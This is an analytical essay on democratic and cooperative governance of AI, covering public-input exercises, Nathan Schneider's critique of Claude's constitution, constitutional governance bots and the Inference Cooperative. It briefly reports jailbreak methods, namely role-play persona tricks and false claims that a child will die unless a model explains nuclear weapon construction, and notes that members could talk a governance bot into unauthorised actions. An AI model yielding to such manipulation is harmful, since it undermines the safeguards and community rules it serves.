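| OpenAI's 2025 survey | OpenAI chose the prompts | OpenAI's internal review |
| CoVal | OpenAI chose the prompts; participants could add criteria | OpenAI, or anyone else who used the data |
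| Global Dialogues | The Collective Intelligence Project and its partners | Each partner for itself |

Participants in Collective Constitutional AI had the most influence over the agenda. In Global Dialogues, partners can submit questions, and the Collective Intelligence Project's *Global Dialogues* lists AI companies and governments as partners. Participants could not enforce the result in any of the four cases, so by this test they had affective voice, even when a company listened carefully.

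*AI needs public oversight, not just corporate control* (Daly, 2026) notes that OpenAI has called for key decisions about AI to go through democratic processes. The company had a reason to keep the final say in 2025, however. Participants judged individual answers without weighing wider risks, for example that a permissive rule would help someone run a mass manipulation campaign. Making their rankings binding would have turned quick reactions into policy. A better-designed assembly could give people information about such risks and time to discuss it, and the company could promise in advance to adopt the result or publish its reasons for refusing.

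Governments can go further, because they can make rules that companies must obey. *⿻ Plurality & 6pack.care* describes a national alignment assembly in Taiwan on deepfake advertisements for investment scams. The assembly could not compel anyone, but in July 2024 Taiwan's elected legislature passed an anti-fraud law that requires large online platforms to verify their advertisers.

A good reply to the whole test is that advisory input can be more representative than a binding vote of a company's members. A random sample of 1,000 people usually comes within about three percentage points of the result for the whole population, whereas fewer than one in a thousand Facebook users took part in the company's final policy vote. In *Who is the public?*, Dai (2026) sees a "yawning gap" between the beliefs and priorities of people in the AI world and those of everyone else. A vote of an AI company's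 workers would mostly record the views of people in the AI world.

Survey panels are not random samples, and Collective Constitutional AI left out people unfamiliar with the technology. Still, binding power and fair representation are separate goals. Workers with board seats could force a company to act but might ignore the public. A company could ignore an assembly that spoke for the public. A stakeholder council chosen by lot, with a contractual right to decide some questions, could provide both power and representation.

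### Schneider on Claude's constitution

Anthropic has changed how it writes rules since the 2023 experiment. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* contrasts the short list of principles it published that year with the 79-page constitution of January 2026, in which the company explains its intentions for Claude's values and behaviour. The change makes public authorship harder, because people can vote on a list of short statements but cannot easily write a long argument together. An assembly might do better to review a draft or settle disputed passages.

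Writing in *America* magazine, Schneider is struck that Anthropic addresses this document to Claude in prose, whereas programmers once had to spell out every step for a machine. He finds the approach reasonable because chatbots already respond to social cues. For example, people get around a model's safeguards by persuading it that it is a different character, or by telling it that a child will die unless it explains how to build a nuclear weapon. He also compares the approach to how employees learn their roles from a sense of their company's personality as well as from rulebooks.

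Schneider mainly criticises a passage in which Anthropic apologises to Claude for developing it in a "nonideal environment" shaped by competition and shortages of time and resources. He reads this as an apology for capitalism. He argues that an ethical model would notice when its maker's conduct fell short of its values, and that the passage seems designed to make it tolerate the compromise. He compares Claude to a spokesperson for a troubled enterprise who learns to rationalise short-term wrongdoing. Schneider had a personal stake, as he was awaiting a settlement payment for three of his books that Anthropic had pirated to train Claude.

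A less cynical reading is that a company should be candid with a model about the conditions of its development, since reassurance could do more harm if the model recognised it as false. Either way, Schneider criticises the company's commercial incentives in the essay but does not object that the public had no part in writing the constitution.

Another critique, in *Lawfare*, points out that AI constitutions are not produced by a democratic process and that no independent body settles disputes over what they mean. *The Code Is Not the Law* (Klaassen and Schroeder, 2026) argues that Anthropic's constitutional language may obscure who holds power over Claude's behaviour. On this point, the idea of effective voice supports a stronger criticism than the one Schneider makes in *America*.

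Schneider is willing to treat a chatbot as a person, and in *Humanity without superiority* he argues that this does not lower the status of human beings. He says human worth should not depend on an ability that machines lack, because they may acquire it, and that people matter to themselves and each other regardless. On this view, addressing Claude as a person can be a practical way to govern it, even without proof that it is conscious.

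### Constitutional agents

Claude's constitution also changed Schneider's mind about online communities. In *Constitutional agents for online governance*, published in February 2026, he described a reluctant "about-face". He had assumed that ending implicit feudalism would require software that applies fixed rules, so that the same votes always produce the same result. Members could add modules to it, such as a referendum on removing an administrator. Such systems proved hard to build, and people found ways to exploit their rules. Even at Social.coop, a cooperative social network he belongs to, the technical team sometimes carries out members' decisions slowly or not at all.

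Schneider now suggests giving each community an AI agent with administrative powers and a constitution that its members write in ordinary language. If members voted to replace a moderator, the agent would check the rule for such votes and change the account permissions. Members would not need a programmer to write the rule or an administrator to carry out the decision.

Schneider published a prototype for Mastodon, social networking software that communities can run on their own servers. The example constitution, Schneider (2026), in *Governance Constitution*, includes these rules:

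- An ordinary proposal needs at least six days of discussion and more votes for than against.
- An amendment needs ten days and at least three times as many votes for as against.
- If anyone casts a "block" vote over a fundamental concern, the proposal needs nine votes in favour for every vote against or block.
- The bot must cite the constitution for everything it does and keep a log that members can read.
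- A two-thirds vote can halt or reverse the bot's actions.

There is no minimum turnout, so one vote in favour and none against would be enough to amend the constitution of a community with thousands of members. The stated reason is that the high thresholds serve a similar purpose, but they don't, because they are ratios and can be met however few people vote.

The arrangement comes closer to effective voice than any of the public-input exercises, since members write the rules and their votes lead directly to action. Enforcement is still incomplete because the person who runs the server keeps "ultimate technical control" in an emergency and could presumably switch the bot off in a dispute.

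The company that trained the underlying model also has influence. A bot built on Claude would have Anthropic's values, and the community's constitution would have to work within them. Schneider hopes a well-written constitution can compensate for a model's biases. His prototype can also run on a model the community hosts itself. This would stop a company from changing the model remotely, but the model would keep the values it learned in training.

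Manipulation may be a more immediate problem. The bot reads members' messages, so a member could try to talk it into an unauthorised action, using the sort of trick Schneider describes in America. His proposal allows for fixed checks, so ordinary software could count the votes and control the most dangerous powers, leaving the AI to interpret unclear rules. He also cites Metagov research suggesting that AI in governance probably just shifts people's effort into managing the bots. That effort may be worthwhile in a group whose administrator would otherwise act without explanation, because members could look up which rule the bot had cited and vote to reverse its decision.

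## Community control of the parts of an AI system

A community that writes a constitution for its own bot still needs a model and a server to run it, and companies usually own both. Schneider's broader approach extends his idea of the governable stack. He divides an AI system into parts and looks for the ones a community could take over.

### Eleven layers

Schneider edited *Collective Governance for AI: Points of Intervention*, which Metagov published in November 2025. A near-final draft in MEDLab's repository also credits him with starting it and lists fifteen contributors. They argue that AI seems ungovernable because people encounter it as a single product from an enormous company. They propose breaking it into parts that are easier to govern, as one would break a hard maths problem into easier ones. For example, a town's library could decide which models to offer, even though the town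 cannot tell a company how to train its next model.

The document divides the AI stack into eleven layers, which fall roughly into three groups:

- Model design, data, training and tuning produce the model. Here, a data cooperative could collect training material with people's consent and pay them for it. Worker ownership of AI labs and alignment assemblies also belong in this group.
- Context, hosting and user experience determine what happens when someone uses the model. Public libraries could host AI services for their towns.
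- Public policy, culture, economics and ecosystems shape everything else. Governments could refuse to buy models unless the models and their providers pass audits on human rights and sustainability.

The contributors borrow the phrase "points of intervention" from the systems thinker Donella Meadows, who stressed the power of feedback loops, where a change in one part of a system changes another part, which then changes the first part further. The contributors suggest, for example, that organised users could put pressure on how developers train and tune models, and that smaller models would be easier for communities to own.

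Each of these is only half of a feedback loop. To complete it, smaller models would have to lead to more community ownership, and the new owners would have to pay for more small models. User pressure also depends on the developer needing users' business. A company that sells a chatbot loses some revenue when a library refuses to pay for it, but a developer that gives its model away loses very little when a library declines to download it.

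### Precedents for shared infrastructure

The Collective Intelligence Project's *Shared Code* cites Visa, the Associated Press, and Linux with Debian as precedents for building infrastructure together. Visa grew out of a card network that competing banks owned jointly from 1970 because none could build a universal payment system alone. American newspapers have shared the cost of distant reporting through the Associated Press since 1846. Volunteers and rival companies improve Linux together, and Debian builds on their work.

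Visa and the Associated Press are closer to a shared AI service than Linux is, because they had to keep paying for staff and equipment. Copying Linux costs almost nothing, whereas every question to a chatbot uses some computing power. Visa and the Associated Press also show how cooperatives can go wrong. Visa sold shares to the public in 2008, and the Associated Press let its members keep out local competitors until the US Supreme Court ruled against it in 1945. The members of both were businesses with money and an urgent common need, and a group of universities fits that description better than a group of people who like chatbots.

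### One request, three routes

If a tenant asks a company's chatbot to explain a letter from her landlord, the letter goes to servers that the company owns or rents. The company adds its own instructions, its model writes a reply, and the company decides how long to keep the conversation, within the limits of the law and any settings it offers her.

She could instead use an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Her own computer then does the inference (running the trained model to answer requests), so the letter never leaves it. She can also write the standing instructions herself. But she can only choose models her computer can run, and many of the most capable ones are too large for a laptop.

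A cooperative's server is a compromise between the two. It can run a larger model than her laptop, and she and the other members can decide which models it offers and what records it keeps. She has to trust the cooperative and its suppliers with the letter, unless encryption hides it from them.

| | Company's chatbot | Open-weight model at home | Cooperative's server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | The company | The model's developer | The model's developer |
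| Training | The company | The developer, though the user can train it further | The developer, though members can pay for further training |
| Rules | The company | The user, within what the developer trained in | The members, within what the developer trained in |
| Hosting | The company and its suppliers | The user | The cooperative and its suppliers |

The tenant gains control over rules and hosting by leaving the company's chatbot, but somebody else still chose the data and trained the model. If the developer trained it to avoid certain political subjects, or used little material on her country's housing law, she and the cooperative inherit the problem and may not be able to find its cause. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the account of training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.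 AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry* (2026) describes a world in which most people download the finished model and almost nobody influences how it is made.

This dependence is milder than a subscriber's, because a developer cannot take back a model that people have already downloaded, and a cooperative can switch to another developer's model. But the developer may decide not to release its next generation of models. Mozilla reports that a major American lab returned to open weights in the summer of 2026. This is good news for cooperatives, but the lab's earlier break from open weights shows that a lab can stop releasing them.

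Public training would reduce the dependence further. A Swiss consortium trained a model called Apertus on public supercomputers and released its weights, data and training code. Many organisations could also train a model together. AI Alliance's *Frontier · Sovereign AI* (2026) reports a first result from September, when four sites in three countries trained shared models by exchanging weights without moving their data. This result shows that the method can work, but not yet that such a group could compete with the largest developers. The tenant would have no vote in either project, though she might trust a public consortium more than a company.

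### The Inference Cooperative

Schneider decided that inference was the layer most suited to a cooperative. Its cost rises with use, so a group can start small without raising much money, and the cost per person falls as the group grows. In *From AI rabbit holes to a warm den*, published in November 2026, he apologises for having "founded an AI startup" to test the idea.

Schneider spent the summer running AI agents through various commercial services from a small computer at home. Some services ran on renewable energy and some offered privacy, but none offered everything he wanted. In late September he registered the address inference.coop. Within a day or two he had built a basic imitation of ChatGPT from open-source tools, which an AI agent called InferenceBot helped him connect.

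The first charter gave Schneider all the power but required that to change once there were 50 members. Membership reached 50 in about a month, and the members agreed to a new charter that lets them adopt binding policies and dismiss him as general manager. Founders often promise to share power without saying when. Tying the change to a number that anyone could check is a practical answer to implicit feudalism, although the founder still had to honour the rule.

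The charter now gives members an effective voice. The legal backing for that voice is less clear, because the cooperative operates under the sponsorship of Metagov, the nonprofit that Schneider helps to lead. If he and the members fell out badly, they would probably need Metagov to respect their vote and whoever holds the passwords to cooperate. According to Inference Cooperative's *Compute Working Group*, the working group should study what members want and propose changes to the computing infrastructure, the members should decide whether to adopt them, and the group should help carry them out.

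The Inference Cooperative charges dues on a sliding scale from $5 a month. Every member gets a vote and the same $15 monthly credit for using the chat service and connecting other software, and can buy more credit. Many members pay $15. If half paid $5 and half paid $15, dues would average $10 a member. Assuming that a dollar of credit costs the cooperative a dollar, computing would then use up all the dues if members spent two thirds of their credit on average, leaving nothing for administration. The cooperative expects to change its prices as use grows and says that members will decide how.

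Members of the cooperative choose models according to what they care about. One option runs models in encrypted enclaves, sealed-off areas of a computer whose contents even the cooperative can't read. Another uses only renewable power, and a third offers models that public bodies have developed. Schneider presents these as alternatives, so a member may have to choose between maximum privacy and renewable power.

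The service combines Swiss servers, inference providers in the European Union and Chinese open-weight models. Renewable power for inference does not reduce the energy already used to train the models, and Schneider admits that they are "still stained by stolen data and dirty energy". He hopes the cooperative can demand better as its purchasing power grows. It has only a little over fifty members, so it would have to grow enormously to get a large developer's attention.

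He says members have built apps with the service, used it to deal with government bureaucracies and contributed code when something broke. This is the founder's account after about two months. The early members also include cybersecurity experts and other enthusiasts, so their participation is a poor guide to what ordinary subscribers would do.

Schneider advised the founders of the Public AI Inference Utility, which gives people access to the Swiss models. He calls it a consumer cooperative, while Public AI's *About us* describes a nonprofit project that Metagov sponsors and Mozilla helps to fund. Another project, co/core, aims to pool members' idle machines into one large computing service. Its developers at Graze warn people not to trust it with confidential work, so it isn't yet suitable for the tenant's letter.

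### A cooperative for universities

Schneider's university had signed a big contract for ChatGPT with, he says, almost no consultation. In *An inference cooperative for academic AI* (June 2026), he suggests that universities jointly own a service that runs open-weight models for their students and staff.

The universities would elect a board, which would hire the managers. The cooperative would charge the universities only what the service cost. Each campus could choose its own models and system prompts. By default, a model might take a student through a problem step by step instead of just giving the answer. The cooperative would rent servers at first, preferably ones that run on renewable energy, and might build its own data centres once it could predict demand. It would skip pre-training, the most expensive part of making a model.

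The members would be universities, so the people who use the service most would not automatically have a vote. After readers pointed this out, Schneider added that students should choose their own representatives on the board from the beginning. He compares the proposal to OCLC, a cooperative that serves libraries, but thinks OCLC's governance "leaves much to be desired".

Schneider offers little evidence on cost. He had AI tools produce financial models, which put the cost per user at or below that of recent university deals with OpenAI and Anthropic, but he says he cannot fully stand behind them. Stronger evidence is that small companies already sell inference at prices close to those of the big providers, even though investors subsidise the big providers' prices. A university would still need to add the cost of support staff, accessibility and legal advice.

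The legal risk may be harder to manage than the computing. Chatbots make factual errors and some have encouraged suicide, and a university that runs its own service can't blame a supplier. Schneider suggests that a group of universities could handle this risk better than one, or that the cooperative could restrict the service to approved uses. Restricting it would be safer, but students who wanted casual help would probably go back to ChatGPT.

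Privacy also conflicts with oversight and research. The cooperative could hide conversations even from its own administrators, but some universities may want to inspect them for cheating. Schneider also raises the possibility of giving approved researchers access to anonymised records, perhaps for a fee, which would be hard to do if the service had made the conversations unreadable.

On 18 June, Schneider was the guest on *Everything Co-op*, Vernon Oakes's radio programme. NCBA CLUSA's *This week on Everything Co-op, Nathan Schneider explores the intersection of co-ops* billed the interview as a discussion of the progress cooperatives had made with AI and what might come next. In November, Schneider said conversations about the university proposal were continuing. He had started the smaller cooperative partly because he was getting impatient.

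### Can cooperatives afford AI, and should they want it?

Some of the most serious doubts come from people who share Schneider's politics. Trebor Scholz, his collaborator on platform cooperativism, and the researcher Stefano Tortorici argue that AI's demand for resources largely excludes cooperatives. They are clearly right about training the most capable models. Anthropic alone has committed hundreds of billions of dollars to computing, and no cooperative of chatbot users could raise anything like that.

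Community control is more realistic for smaller, specialised models. READ-COOP, a European cooperative that the Metagov document mentions, develops and hosts AI that transcribes images of historical documents. In October 2024 it had 227 members in 30 countries and about 235,000 registered users. It is a success, although almost none of its users have a vote.

The objection is weakest when applied to inference. According to Mozilla, in September 2026 the best open model scored three points below the best closed model on a widely used index of AI performance, at 60% of the price. Open models were about four months behind, and the gap widens again with each new release. Mozilla judges that either kind can handle tasks that take less than about eight hours. A cooperative can therefore offer a very good model without training one, and tasks such as explaining a landlord's letter don't require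 the best model.

But cheap inference also helps companies, which can cut their prices or give the service away to attract customers. A cooperative with $5 dues cannot compete on price, so its members need another reason to stay, such as privacy or a vote in how it is run.

Owning the hardware is riskier than renting it. In *Cooperative Data Centers*, Merk studies GAD eG, a cooperative that ran data centres in Germany. She argues that such cooperatives can form when members save money, share risk and trust one another. As costs rise and the market consolidates, they may move towards demutualisation, or becoming ordinary companies. The university plan could face a similar risk in its later stages, when members would have to pay for buildings and equipment even if students lost interest.

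Scholz still pursues cooperative AI. Schneider built inference.coop as a project for Scholz's course "AI Without Bosses", and Co-operative News interviewed Scholz for *Co-ops and their allies gather in Bangkok to shape AI* (2026), before a conference on the subject. A Stanford Social Innovation Review article on his idea of a "solidarity stack" describes community computing projects as experimental and small, but suggests that city governments could build on them to create a public option.

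Josh Davis, who writes about cooperatives, takes a harder line and says they should avoid generative AI. Lower prices don't resolve his ethical objection, because a model trained on pirated books doesn't become more acceptable when it gets cheaper. A cooperative that makes AI more pleasant to use may also increase demand for it.

Hypha's *The Other AI* argues from inside a worker cooperative that AI is unlikely to disappear from workplaces, and that workers who control their own organisation can decide what to do with any time it saves, such as moving to a four-day week. Schneider's experience suggests that members would need some discipline to stop working when the shorter week ended. He writes that AI agents let him do so much that he feels he should be doing more, and that he can start checking on them constantly.

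### *AI, I tried to love you*

Whether this effort is worthwhile depends partly on how useful AI is. Schneider gave his own view of its usefulness in *AI, I tried to love you*, which describes roughly a year of experiments. He wrote it in August 2026, about a month before he registered inference.coop.

For small tasks, Schneider used models that run on his own computer or phone, mainly Google's Gemma. He ran his agents on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer. He lacked the hardware to run models capable of powering the agents, so he rented access to open-weight models through a cloud service. He also used the Gemini chatbot that his university provides and Duck.ai, a website that offers several companies' models with more privacy than those companies usually give.

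AI coding impressed Schneider most at first. He could build prototypes for a few dozen or a few hundred dollars, compared with the few thousand he had previously paid collaborators. But hardly anyone used the prototypes, and he suspects this was because he had built them alone. He decided to code less with AI and to bring in human collaborators before using it.

He was more positive about using AI for research. He found his agents' weekly digests of news and papers useful enough to keep, but grew uncomfortable when AI helped him with methods of analysis he could not fully explain. Writing with AI went badly. He used a chatbot to develop ideas for a conference abstract and rewrote nearly every sentence, and the abstract was rejected. He admits that this is a sample of one. However, AI could transcribe his handwriting, so he now drafts more by hand.

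Schneider tried to design a course that used as much AI as possible, but abandoned it because he thought students would learn less. At home, he uses an AI agent to run a server for his children's favourite computer game, but he concludes that AI should mostly stay out of the house unless it helps people spend time together.

Schneider's overall verdict was "Meh", but he still hoped that AI tools can serve their users' interests instead of monitoring them for a company, that they can help people work together instead of replacing one another, and that people can more or less ignore AI for most of what matters in life and work. The Inference Cooperative tries to achieve the first two, and in November he wrote that sharing the tools with other members had turned lonely experiments into something sociable.

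The essay describes one person's use of AI, mostly of small or open-weight models, and Schneider did not test the strongest systems available at the time. He also refused to give his agents access to his email and calendar, where an assistant might have saved him the most time. Better models might well change his view of coding or research, but they would be less likely to change his view of teaching, because he thinks students come to a classroom to learn from a teacher.
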